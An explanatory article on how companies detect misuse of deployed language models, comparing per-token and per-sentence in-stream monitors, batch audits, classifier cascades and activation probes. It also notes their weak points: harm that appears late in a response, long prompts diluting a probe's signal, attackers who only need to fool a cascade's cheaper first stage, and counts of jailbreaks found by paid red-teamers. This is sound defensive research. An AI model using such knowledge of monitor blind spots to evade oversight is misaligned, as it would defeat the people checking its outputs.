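# Checking AI outputs one at a time or in batches: how misuse of deployed models is detected

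## What is the difference between checking outputs one at a time and auditing them in batches?

Misuse detection means finding people who use a deployed artificial intelligence (AI) model to do harm, such as writing malware or running a propaganda campaign. A deployed model is one that a company has opened to customers through a chat website or a programming interface. Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but this training does not stop all misuse, so they also use separate systems to monitor the models. Monitoring inputs and outputs is now standard for the most capable systems, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitors for Google's Gemini models.

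A monitor can judge each output by itself as the model produces it, in time to block a harmful one. A company can also collect a day's outputs and examine them together, which takes longer but reveals patterns that no single output contains. The distinction comes from ordinary data processing and is much older than language models.

### One cheque and the day's total

A clerk or machine at a bank can check a cheque's signature and date as soon as it arrives, because neither check depends on any other cheque. The total value of the day's cheques can be calculated only after the last one has come in. *Appendix C* of a handbook for US bank examiners describes both steps. A high-speed reader captures the details of each cheque, and at the end of the workday the bank balances the batch totals against its ledgers. Large computers came to divide work in the same way. IBM's *Mainframe workloads*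 sorts most of their work into batch processing and online transaction processing, and IBM's *Mainframes working after hours* describes nightly jobs that consolidate the day's transactions and send exception reports to the branches.

A step that needs only one input can start as soon as that input is ready, which lowers latency, the wait between an input and its result. If a step needs every record, it can't start until the last one is ready.

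A flow check examines one output as the model produces or completes it, without waiting for others. An in-stream check is a flow check that runs while the model is still writing and can stop it midway. A batch audit examines a set of outputs together after the set is complete.

The comparison with a bank is imperfect because a bank closes its books at a fixed hour and counts later deposits towards the next day, whereas people use a popular model around the clock. Akidau (2015), in *Streaming 101*, calls such endless data "unbounded". Engineers have long split it into windows, such as one day each, and run a batch job on each window. But some records reach the logs late and miss their window, and a user's session that runs past midnight ends up in two batches. Longer windows divide fewer sessions but delay the result, and code to rejoin the divided sessions makes the system more complicated.

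### What monitors read, and how to score them

A language model writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. An output is everything the model produces in response to one prompt, and an exchange is the user's prompt and the output together. A conversation is made up of exchanges, and one account may have a great many conversations. Some models also work as agents, which run commands and call other programs as well as writing text. The record of an agent's run is called a trace or transcript.

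Misuse means using the model for a harmful purpose that the company's rules forbid. The text alone does not always show whether a use is misuse. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that helps a defender secure a computer system can also help a user break into one.

Most monitors are built around a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, here harmful and harmless. The classifier usually gives each item a score, and the monitor flags any item whose score reaches a threshold and lets the rest pass. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) had monitors score agents' traces for suspicion from 1 to 10. An operator can raise or lower the threshold to suit the number of false alarms that its human reviewers have time for. When an item is flagged, the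 company may block the output, run a more expensive check or put the case in a reviewer's queue.

Two rates describe how well a monitor works. Recall is the share of harmful items it catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Recall means little without the false-positive rate, since a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall. Lowering the threshold for flagging can raise both rates but can't reduce either. Alfano and colleagues tested a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes to produce each token. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless traces, the classifier caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks of text in the test. A separate language model that read only the text caught 72.7%.

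Recall and false-positive rates can also be calculated over different units. In that test, recall is calculated over chunks, while the false-positive limit applies to whole traces. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, calculate recall over campaigns. They count a campaign spread over many conversations as caught once the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, so a recall of 80% could leave most of the harmful requests unflagged. The limits on false alarms also differ widely. Pramod and colleagues report recall at a false-positive rate below 10%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic on systems meant for real customers, set several of their thresholds so that the classifier refused 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations.

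The last basic measure is the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful. It is low in ordinary use and usually much higher in tests. Half of the transcripts in the main split-task portion of the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues are harmful (582 of 1,165), and Brown and colleagues mixed their attacks into ten or a hundred times as many harmless conversations. The base rate does not affect recall, which is calculated only from harmful traffic, or the false-positive rate, which is calculated only from harmless traffic. But it strongly affects the proportion of flags that are correct.

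### Unit, time and memory

The labels "streaming" and "batch", often applied to monitors, combine three properties that can vary separately: what the monitor evaluates, when it evaluates it, and what information it retains. Pramod and colleagues make similar distinctions in their formal definition of a monitor, which consists of a view (the part of the trace it receives), a cadence (the points at which it evaluates) and a scoring function. They treat whether the monitor keeps state as a further design choice.

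A monitor may examine a token, an output, an exchange, a conversation, an account or all of a company's traffic, and the unit it examines limits what it can find. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's system, which had one classifier for prompts and another for outputs alone. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the prompt classifier with one that reads the response alongside the prompt, because some outputs look harmless without the request they answer. Larger units matter for the same reason. In a split task, a user divides a harmful job into requests that each look harmless, and the harm shows only when someone reads the requests together.

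A monitor may check an output before the user receives it, while the model is writing it, after its release, or on a schedule. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, a manual page for Amazon's model-hosting service Bedrock, shows that this timing has little to do with the unit being checked. Bedrock's filter scans a response in chunks, and the customer chooses between two modes that use the same rules and the same unit but scan at different times. In synchronous mode, the service holds each chunk back until the scan has finished, so the user waits a little longer. In asynchronous mode, it sends each chunk at once and scans it in the background. If the scan finds a problem, the service blocks the chunks that follow, but the user may already have read the offending one.

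A stateless monitor judges each item from that item alone, while a stateful monitor also uses information kept from earlier items. Whether a monitor is stateful can depend on what counts as an item. The activation-reading classifier of Alfano and colleagues is recurrent, so it carries information from one token to the next. This makes it stateful over tokens, but provides no information about earlier activity on other accounts.

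The table classifies six kinds of monitor on all three dimensions. Most are in commercial use, but the live clustering monitor is a research system that Brown and colleagues tested on simulated traffic. Two entries come from Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) and Microsoft's data-privacy documentation for its Azure cloud service.

| Monitor | Unit judged | Time of judgement | Memory |
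|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock response filter (AWS) | Chunk of a response | Just before or just after the chunk's release, as the customer chooses | None described beyond the response |
| Exchange classifier (Cunningham and colleagues) | Exchange, within its conversation | On the prompt, then repeatedly during writing | Stateless between conversations |
| Human abuse review (Microsoft) | Single prompts and outputs | After release | Stateful: signs of recurring abuse prompt the review |
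| Hierarchical summarisation (Anthropic) | Account | After release | Uses summaries of many interactions |
| Periodic clustering (described by Brown and colleagues) | All traffic | On a schedule | Uses all stored transcripts |
| Live clustering (Brown and colleagues) | Related requests from several accounts | At each new request | Stateful |

By "streaming", most people mean something close to the exchange classifier, and by "batch", something close to periodic clustering. Hierarchical summarisation is also a batch method. A model summarises individual interactions, and the summaries are then analysed for signs of misuse at the account level. Anthropic uses it for behaviour that may look like a violation "only in aggregate", such as an automated influence operation.

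The other rows fit the two terms less well. Human review at Microsoft is one example. Automated systems look for signs of recurring abuse by a customer, and when they find some, the company may select a sample of that customer's prompts and outputs. AI models review the sample by default, and authorised employees may then review it too, retrieving particular items by their request numbers. An employee can judge a single exchange hours after the customer received it, which requires only that the company has kept the text. That is too late for a flow check, and it isn't a batch audit either, because the employee need not examine a whole set. Microsoft also uses its classifiers' verdicts on single prompts and outputs as signals when it searches for patterns.

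Live clustering, by contrast, assesses many items together without waiting for a batch to close. Brown and colleagues' system groups each new request with similar earlier ones from other accounts and tracks how much suspicion each group has accumulated. When a group has accumulated enough, a language model reads the most suspicious requests together and decides whether to allow the newest. The tracked level of suspicion is a running aggregate, meaning a total, score or cluster that the system updates with every new item. Banks have long kept a running aggregate for each customer, the account balance.

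### The other meaning of "streaming"

Software developers use "streaming" to mean displaying a chatbot's answer word by word as the model produces it, which has nothing to do with monitoring. OpenAI's *Streaming API responses* explains that the company's programming interface generates the entire output before sending it by default. With streaming switched on, the user can read the beginning while the model is still producing the rest. The guide warns that this makes moderation more difficult, because a partial answer may be harder to evaluate. Developers can request moderation scores along with the text, but the scores arrive only once the full output is available, and by then the user may have read nearly all of it.

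In data engineering, "streaming" has several other meanings. Akidau, who had worked on streaming systems at Google, complained that people used the word for endless data, fast results and approximate results, and proposed reserving it for processing engines designed for infinite data sets. From here on, "streaming" means only what developers mean by it, which is sending text to the user as the model writes it. "Batch" is also ambiguous. The exchange classifier of Cunningham and colleagues takes in tokens "in batches as they are sampled", but these are small groups of tokens within one response, so it is still an in-stream check.

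### Are partial totals useless?

For many totals, a batch computation can give a usable answer before it has processed every record, although textbook accounts often say it cannot. Hellerstein, Haas and Wang (1997), in *Online Aggregation*, proposed a database that shows a running answer while it works through the records, with a confidence interval indicating how far off that answer may still be. Fashing and President's lecture slides on that work, also titled *Online Aggregation*, show a query for the average grade in a course. After 14% of the work, the estimate is 2.6336, give or take 0.065, at 95% confidence, which is precise enough for most purposes.

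The estimate relies on the database returning records in random order, so that the early ones resemble the rest. Traffic to a model does not arrive in random order. The people using it at three in the morning are not a random sample of the day's users, so an average taken at that hour may be far from the average for the whole day.

A plain count needs no such assumption, because it can only rise. If a company investigates every account with more than 50 flagged exchanges in a day, it can begin as soon as an account passes 50, even if that happens at ten in the morning. A share can also fall, so an account with half of its exchanges flagged at ten may finish the day at 2%. Other questions can only be answered with the complete set. The bank cannot confirm that its cheques match its ledgers while one cheque is missing, and a company cannot say that a day's traffic contained no trace of some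 campaign when it has looked at only 14% of it.

Akidau went further and argued that a well-designed system for data that never stops arriving can do everything a batch system does, though perhaps not with the same efficiency. He was an advocate for such systems, and his claim depends on storage that keeps the running state correct when machines fail. If he is right, a company could add up its flags as they arrive, and waits until the end of the day only for reasons of cost or convenience.

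## How can an output be checked while it is still being written?

Chatbot users want to start reading at once, but a check needs enough text to judge, and a company cannot take back text that a user has already received. A chat website can clear a harmful answer from the screen, but the user may have copied it by then, and a program that calls the model through its programming interface has already stored it. According to *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026), a company whose classifier needs the complete response can either hold the response back until the check has finished, which makes the user wait, or show the text first and risk exposing the user to something harmful.

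### How much text to hold back

How long a user waits for text to appear depends on how much of it the provider checks at a time. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second. If the provider checks only finished responses, the user sees nothing during the 20 seconds it takes to write a 1,000-token response. If the provider checks and releases one sentence at a time, a 25-token first sentence appears after half a second plus the time the check takes.

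| Unit checked | Wait before the first words appear | Checks per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Finished response | 20 seconds plus one check | 1 |
| Sentence of 25 tokens | 0.5 seconds plus one check | 40 |
| Token | 0.02 seconds plus one check | 1,000 |

A check on the finished response has the whole context. Monitors that give a verdict at every token read each token together with the prompt and everything the model has written so far, because a single token means almost nothing on its own. That unfinished text is called a prefix. Sentence-level monitors also judge prefixes, but only at the end of each sentence, when a thought is complete.

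OpenAI's Guardrails is a software package that lets developers add checks to their applications. Its documentation page, *Streaming vs Blocking*, describes a tradeoff between safety and speed. In the default blocking mode, which the page labels "safe", the software completes every check before it shows any output. With streaming on, the checks on the prompt still come first, but the user sees the output immediately while the output checks run alongside. OpenAI warns that violating content "may briefly appear" before a check triggers. It recommends blocking for high-assurance and compliance-critical uses, and streaming for low-risk applications in which delay matters. The page lists only these two modes, but Amazon's Bedrock service also has a synchronous mode that releases text in small checked pieces.

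### Training a classifier on unfinished text

The simplest in-stream check takes a classifier trained on complete responses and runs it again each time the text grows. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, found that this works badly. They trained classifiers from Qwen2.5, a family of open models, and mainly reported macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses. F1 combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct) and has a maximum of 1. The largest classifier scored 0.93 on complete responses but only 0.79 when it judged every prefix. It still caught 98% of the harmful responses, but it stopped 37% of the harmless ones, up from 7%.

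Li and colleagues therefore built a monitor that learns from unfinished text. It needed training data with a label on every token, which is expensive to produce by hand. They began with about 43,000 responses, each already labelled harmful or harmless as a whole. A language model then labelled each sentence, and the researchers dropped any response whose sentence labels contradicted its overall label. Within each harmful sentence, they marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and left words such as prepositions unmarked. The resulting dataset, FineHarm, contains 29,000 prompt-response pairs. The marking rule is crude, and the researchers acknowledge that it may miss some nuances of harmful content.

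Their monitor, the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM), trains two scorers on top of one language model. The token scorer estimates after each token whether the response is harmful, and the response scorer gives one verdict at the end. A third part of the training ties the two together. If *r* is the predicted probability that the whole response is harmful and *t* is the highest score of any token in it, training adds the penalty

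−log(1 − *r* + *r* × *t*).

When *r* is 0.9 and *t* is 0.2, the expression in brackets is 0.28 and the penalty is large. When *t* rises to 0.95, the expression is about 0.96 and the penalty almost disappears. The penalty therefore trains the token scorer to flag some point in any response that turns out to be harmful, and the token scores come to partly reflect how such responses usually continue. Without the penalty, the medium-sized monitor's macro F1 fell from 0.98 to 0.93.

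After training, the researchers discard the response scorer. In use, SCM counts the tokens that score above a threshold and stops the response when the count reaches a preset number, *k*. A children's service might choose a lower *k* than a customer-service chatbot. As Li and colleagues raised *k*, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91.

On FineHarm's test set, all three sizes of SCM reached a macro F1 above 0.95, and the largest scored 0.97, compared with 0.79 for the repeated classifier. SCM stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average. About half of the stops came within the first 10% of the response, and over 80% came within the first 30%.

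If the company shows the text as the model writes it, the user has already read that 18%. The harmful responses in FineHarm average about 416 words, so the user has seen roughly 75 words. About a third of the words in these responses are labeled harmful. In a 1,000-token response at 50 tokens a second, the stop comes after 180 tokens, or 3.6 seconds. That may be early enough to withhold most of a long set of instructions, but it is too late for an insult or a threat.

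The high scores also depend on the test data, which came from the same source as the training data. *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a rival monitor from the Chinese company Alibaba, tested the largest SCM on eight collections of responses. The SCM's F1 score was 0.973 on FineHarm but averaged 0.782 across all eight. It was 0.590 on XSTest, which contains harmless responses worded like harmful ones.

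### Finding the point where a response turns harmful

FineHarm's labels mark which words belong to harmful sentences. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen3Guard-Stream, a monitor trained on labels that mark the token at which a response becomes harmful.

To find that token in a harmful response, the team took the prefix ending at each position and had several language models continue it. They flagged the position if at least 85% of the completed responses were unsafe or controversial. This test alone would flag some harmless prefixes, because a model may continue harmlessly worded text in a harmful way. So another model judged the prefix on its own, under instructions not to guess what came next. The team labeled the first token that failed both tests, and every token after it, as harmful.

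The finished monitor has two classification heads, which are small output layers attached to one shared language model. One rates the user's prompt, and the other rates each token of the response. The chatbot and the monitor receive the prompt at the same time, and the surrounding software can end the conversation at that point. If the conversation continues, the monitor receives each new token as the chatbot produces it. Both heads rate severity as safe, controversial or unsafe, and a company can decide whether to treat controversial text as unsafe. To avoid acting on a momentary error, the monitor flags a response only when it rates two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial.

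The Qwen Team compared its streaming monitor with Qwen3Guard-Gen, its own classifier for complete responses. On seven sets of English responses, the monitor's three sizes averaged 1.9 to 2.8 F1 points (out of 100) lower than their counterparts, so reading unfinished text reduced accuracy only slightly. To test timing, annotators marked the first harmful sentence in each of 813 responses. The monitor's first flag fell in that sentence in 86% of them. In a separate test on 569 outputs that also contained the model's written reasoning, which is longer and less orderly than a finished answer, the monitor detected the harm within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

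The streaming version processes each token once. In a simulation run for comparison, Qwen3Guard-Gen received the whole text again after every 32 tokens. Rereading a 1,000-token response this way means processing nearly 17,000 tokens in total, and the excess grows with the length of the response.

### Forecasting where the text will go

A monitor that looks for the boundary can't act until the text has crossed it. Kavumba and colleagues designed StreamGuard to act sooner. For each prefix, it estimates the expected harm of the response's likely continuations. A response that has only introduced instructions for building a bomb contains nothing usable yet, but most of its likely continuations do, so StreamGuard should give it a high score.

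The training targets come from sampling. For a given prefix, the researchers had four language models write four continuations each. A safety classifier scored all 16 completed responses between 0 and 1, and the average became the target for that prefix:

target = (score₁ + score₂ + … + score₁₆) / 16.

If 12 continuations score 1 and four score 0, the target is their average, 0.75. A common opening such as "The" gets a low target even when it comes from a response that turned out to be harmful, because most continuations of it are harmless. The sampling happens before deployment, and in use StreamGuard scores the prefix directly.

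Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream on the same 813 harmful responses. They counted a stop as on time if it came by the end of the sentence annotators had marked.

| Monitor (largest size) | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict setting | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

The improvement in on-time stops amounts to about 22 responses out of 813. Every response in this test was harmful, so the test can't show whether the gain came from stopping more responses of every kind, harmless ones included. A separate test on the harmless part of XSTest suggests that it did not, since StreamGuard flagged 4.5% of those responses and Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 4.6%. The definition of "on time" is generous, though, because a user who receives text as the model writes it could read the whole harmful sentence before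 a stop that still counts as on time.

StreamGuard stopped earlier when its target was the worst of the 16 continuations instead of the average. On-time stops rose to 95.1%, but the share of harmless XSTest responses it flagged also rose, from 4.5% to 6.8%.

### Releasing only checked sentences

A faster monitor shortens the exposure but can't remove it if the text goes straight to the user. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts a buffer between the model and the screen. The model writes its first sentence into the buffer, where the user can't see it. While the model writes the second sentence, SentGuard checks the prompt and the first. If it finds no problem, the software shows the first sentence, and SentGuard then checks the first two sentences together. Otherwise, the software intervenes before either sentence appears.

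The model keeps writing while SentGuard checks each finished sentence, so the delays from the checks don't add up. Each check takes 36 milliseconds. At 50 tokens a second, a 25-token sentence is ready after 0.5 seconds and appears at about 0.54 seconds. The next is ready at 1 second and appears at about 1.04. The last sentence of a 1,000-token response appears only 36 milliseconds after the model finishes writing it, though the user stays a sentence behind the model throughout.

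Yu and colleagues measured the buffer's benefit by replaying responses, which averaged 160 tokens, in 16 short pieces. If the model had to pause for every check, the 16 checks would add 576 milliseconds. With the buffer, they added 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the model wrote each piece faster than SentGuard could check the previous one, so the added delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds. These figures exclude the wait for the first piece, which is unavoidable in any system that releases only checked text.

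To train SentGuard, the researchers built StreamSafe, a set of 62,000 complete and partial conversations with labels at sentence boundaries. They took extra samples around the sentence where a response first turned harmful. Like Li and colleagues, they found that training on partial responses as well as complete ones helped a great deal. On the public test set WildGuardTest, it raised the share of harmful responses caught by the end of the first sentence from 54% to 83%, compared with training only on complete responses.

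Across five test sets, SentGuard caught about 80% of harmful responses within one sentence and 90.5% within two. It wrongly flagged 7.41% of harmless responses at some point. The first sentence of roughly one in five harmful responses was released without a flag, so the buffer protects users only from text that the monitor flags on its first check. That sentence may often have been harmless, since sentences are counted from the start of the response and not from where the harm begins.

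### Scoring inside the model that writes the text

SCM, Qwen3Guard-Stream, StreamGuard and SentGuard are separate language models that run beside the one they monitor. A company that runs its own model can instead use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. The model has already computed these while processing the text, so the probe repeats little of that work.

PGuard, Lin and colleagues' monitor, works this way inside SGLang, a serving engine (the software that runs a model for many users at once). As the monitored model processes each token, PGuard copies the activations from three of its layers and combines them, giving more weight to the layers that are most informative at that position. One version judges each token's activations alone, while two others keep a running memory of earlier tokens, as the recurrent classifier of Alfano and colleagues does. Small classifiers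 then turn the result into probabilities for 29 kinds of harm, and the engine sends these scores out with the text. PGuard does not intervene itself, but the application that receives the scores can report the response, interrupt it or steer it elsewhere.

PGuard can score every token, but a company can have it score only every tenth token while still updating its memory at each one. Harmful text is then scored at most nine tokens after it appears, or 0.18 seconds at 50 tokens a second. On the largest model Lin and colleagues tried, the monitor slowed output by 0.8% to 2.3%.

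On the eight collections of responses where SCM averaged 0.782, a version of PGuard with memory averaged 0.858. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which builds on the same underlying model, averaged 0.830, and the best classifier of complete responses averaged 0.881. PGuard flagged 86.3% of the harmful responses it detected within the first 10% of their tokens, a figure that excludes the harmful responses it missed.

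Two earlier systems also read activations while the model writes. NExT-Guard uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. It picks out the safety-related features and scores each token by them, so it needs no training on labelled tokens. Lin and colleagues measured an average F1 of 0.634 for it on the same eight collections. They chose the threshold themselves because no official setting had been published, and a different one might have raised the score. Kelp treats risk as a hidden quantity that changes as the text is written, and learns to estimate it from labels on whole responses.

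A probe is trained on the activations of one particular model, so PGuard has to be retrained for each new model, even within the same family. A business that rents a model and receives only its text cannot use a probe, but it can use StreamGuard or SentGuard, which need only the text.

### Two ways to misjudge a prefix

A monitor that reads unfinished text can stop a harmless response because its opening sounds dangerous. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the phrase "how to overdose", where a monitor may stop the response at "overdose" even if the rest of the text is about preventing an overdose. A check on the finished response could take the rest of the sentence into account.

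FreoStream is a small cascade of two checks. A small version of Qwen3Guard-Stream checks every token. When it flags one as unsafe, a second check predicts in outline how the response will continue, reasons about the text as a whole and gives its own verdict. The software stops the response only if both verdicts are unsafe. StreamGuard also considers possible continuations, but it does so during training, while FreoStream does so during use and only for text that has already been flagged.

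Wang and colleagues tested FreoStream on GPT-4o's responses to four sets of harmless but sensitive requests. The small monitor alone wrongly stopped 28.37% of the responses on average, and FreoStream stopped 7.20%. Without the second check, the rate returned to 28.71%, so almost all of the improvement came from that check. With DeepSeek-R1 as the chatbot, FreoStream reduced wrongful stops from 19.38% to 9.37%. The second check runs while the chatbot continues to write, which saves time but lets the user keep reading until the check finishes, unless a buffer holds the text back.

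The opposite mistake is to let a response through because its harm appears only near the end. Li and colleagues describe a response that begins by explaining that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, then turns, after the word "However", to a step-by-step guide for people who want to poach anyway. A monitor is right to pass the text before that word, but so much harmless text may cause it to miss the guide when it begins. In other responses, the sentences are harmful only in combination.

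Wang and colleagues also tried to reduce these misses by retraining the small monitor on the reasoning data they had produced for the second check. They kept only the part of each training update that pointed in the same direction as an update from ordinary safety labels. In tests with requests designed to get past a model's safeguards, the share of successful attacks fell from 17.18% to 12.51%. It would have been 12.03% without the second check, because that check occasionally cancels correct alarms as well as false ones.

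The timing tests provide little evidence about late harm. The Qwen Team and Kavumba and colleagues used 813 responses, and in 91% of them the sentence marked as harmful was the first one. A monitor could therefore do very well on these tests and still miss the poaching guide. A company can also check the finished response to catch harm that the in-stream check missed. If the company showed the text as it was being written, the user will already have the answer, but the final check can still lead to action against the account.

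### Many looks, many chances to be wrong

A monitor that looks at a response 1,000 times has 1,000 chances to raise a false alarm, and one is enough to stop the text. If each look has a probability *p* of being wrong, and the looks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in *n* looks is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 0.01% per token and *n* is 1,000 tokens, the monitor would wrongly flag about 9.5% of harmless responses. Checking 40 times, once for each sentence, would lower this to 0.4% at the same error rate. To meet Anthropic's 0.1% limit on refusals with 1,000 independent checks of each response, a monitor could make only about one error in a million checks.

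In practice, the checks are correlated. The prefix ending at token 501 shares its first 500 tokens with the previous prefix, so a monitor that didn't flag the previous one usually won't flag this one either. If all 1,000 checks always agreed, the rate for the whole response would stay at 0.01%. The true rate is between that and the 9.5% that independent checks would give.

Yu and colleagues measured how repeated checks affect false alarms by running several existing classifiers at every sentence boundary. They counted a harmless response as a false alarm if the classifier flagged it at any boundary. On StreamSafe, Qwen3Guard-Gen scored an F1 of 0.953 when it judged complete responses once, but flagged 45.39% of harmless responses when it judged every prefix. WildGuard, another classifier for complete responses, scored 0.954 on the first test and flagged 45.15% on the second. Some of these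 errors come from the number of checks and some from the classifiers' unfamiliarity with unfinished text, and the test doesn't separate the two. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which was trained on prefixes, flagged 12.59%. StreamSafe is SentGuard's own benchmark, and on one of the public test sets SentGuard flagged 15.20% of harmless responses.

These test sets are full of sensitive subjects, and false alarms are less common in ordinary conversations. On harmless responses from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, Lin and colleagues found that SCM flagged 9.06%, the PGuard versions between 4.4% and 5.4%, and Qwen3Guard-Stream 1.94%, which would still interrupt about one harmless response in 50.

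Designers reduce these alarms by relying on more than one look. SCM requires *k* harmful tokens, Qwen3Guard-Stream requires two in a row, and Anthropic's probes average their scores over neighbouring tokens. If looks were independent, the two-in-a-row rule would reduce the 9.5% to about 0.001%. The rule is much weaker than that because a monitor that misreads one prefix tends to misread the next. Among the responses that PGuard flagged in one test by Lin and colleagues, about 93% had scores that stayed high for at least 50 tokens in a row under one of the versions with memory, compared with 60% to 69% under the version without memory. Waiting for more harmful tokens removes brief spikes, but it does little when the monitor mistakes an entire page on overdose prevention for instructions.

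## What does it cost to check every output, and how often is the check wrong?

Checking everything a model writes uses computing power and interrupts some harmless work. The computing can be expensive because a classifier that can judge a language model's output is usually a language model itself. A monitor about as capable as the model it checks could double the cost of running the service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Anthropic has published figures for both computing use and interruptions to harmless work across several versions of one system, Constitutional Classifiers. These figures show how far each has fallen and why.

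### The first Constitutional Classifiers

The system takes its name from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. Under the rules on chemical weapons, the model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help anyone purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes example conversations from these rules, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on those conversations.

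*Constitutional Classifiers* describes an early prototype that refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. Its designers had put strictness first because they were about to pay outsiders to try to break it. For the next version, they added many more harmless topics to the constitution, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. Running the model with these classifiers took 23.7% more computing power than running it alone, and an extra 0.38% of conversations were refused. The new version blocked 95% of a large set of attempts to extract chemical-weapons information, compared with 14% for the model's own training alone.

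Both figures are approximate. The researchers estimated the computing power from the amount used per token on a random sample of real queries, and they assumed that the software ran the classifiers efficiently. The refusal figure is based on about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, so sampling error alone would allow a true rate from about 0.2% to 0.6%. The refusal rate also depends on how much the rules cover. The same methods refused about 1.74% of traffic when the constitution covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones.

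### Reading the response together with its prompt

The first version used separate classifiers for prompts and outputs. Without the prompt, the output classifier could not reliably tell whether an instruction to heat a mixture to 80 degrees for two hours and then filter it came from a cookery lesson or a recipe for a weapon. The purpose of some prompts also becomes clear only once the model starts to answer.

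The exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* handles both cases by reading the prompt and response together. Cunningham and colleagues found that this needed no special training, because their existing prompt classifier worked well when they gave it the response too.

To measure the improvement, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a single method that would make the model answer eight forbidden questions about weapons. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives. Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older pair of classifiers, or 0.0187 per thousand. They found two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, or 0.0089 per thousand.

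The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older pair of classifiers. It used a larger model for everything, whereas the older pair used a small model to read outputs.

### How a cascade saves money

A cascade runs a cheap check on everything and an expensive check only on what the cheap one flags. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), give its cost as

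total cost = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂,

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the two checks and *f* is the fraction of harmless traffic that goes on to the second. They leave harmful traffic out of the formula because there is too little of it to affect the bill.

In Anthropic's first cascade, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the expensive one and escalated about 10% of exchanges. The cascade therefore cost about 43% as much as running the expensive classifier on all traffic (0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43). With newer models and better engineering as well, the whole system was 5.4 times cheaper than the single exchange classifier. The newer second-stage classifier would have cut the cost threefold even without a cascade.

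A cascade can also keep refusals down, even if its first check raises many false alarms, because a flag at that stage only leads to a closer look. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to passing a request up to a manager.

A two-stage cascade limits recall, because a harmful exchange that gets past the first check never reaches the second. If the first check catches 95 of 100 harmful exchanges and the second recognises 95% of those, the cascade catches about 90. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that this limit matters more against people trying to evade detection, since they only have to fool the weaker model used for the first check.

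### How a linear probe works

In the first cascade, the cheap classifier accounted for about 77% of the total cost, so any further saving had to come mainly from there. Anthropic replaced it with a linear probe, the simplest kind of classifier that reads a model's activations. For each token *t*, the probe multiplies every activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

*z*ₜ = *w* · *a*ₜ + *b*,

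where *a*ₜ is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. A positive score means that the probe rates the text as more likely harmful than not. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*ₜ)) turns the score into a probability.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much computation two kinds of check need for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier built on the 4-billion-parameter version needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

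To keep one accidental high score from stopping a response, the researchers average the scores in training over a sliding window of the last *M* tokens:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / *M*.

Averaging scores over a window of about 16 tokens worked best. Suppose one token scores +8 and the 15 before it score −2. The high score alone would mean a 99.97% probability of harm, but the average is −1.375, which means about 20%. Averaging delays true alarms a little. If a run of tokens scoring −2 is followed by a run scoring +2, the average turns positive at the ninth harmful token, which takes 0.18 seconds at 50 tokens a second.

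When the probe is in use, a moving average replaces the window:

*E*ₜ = *α* × *z*ₜ + (1 − *α*) × *E*ₜ₋₁.

The constant *α* sets how quickly old scores fade. The software only has to store one number between tokens, while a sliding window would need the last 16 scores.

Training is also difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score every token. If two responses share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the opening's score towards 50%, since half of its examples are labelled "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues weight each token's error in proportion to e^(*z̄*ₜ), so tokens that the probe already rates as harmless count for very little. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, but it is penalised heavily for a confident alarm in a harmless response. In their tests, averaging and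 weighting each helped, and combining them worked best.

In Google's tests, a linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole text missed 99% of harmful requests that researchers had placed in very long prompts, because hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens diluted the signal. The probe they chose for further work, which takes weighted averages over windows of 10 tokens and keeps the highest, missed 3%. They trained both probes only on short prompts. Training on long ones also helped, but it cost 22 times as much.

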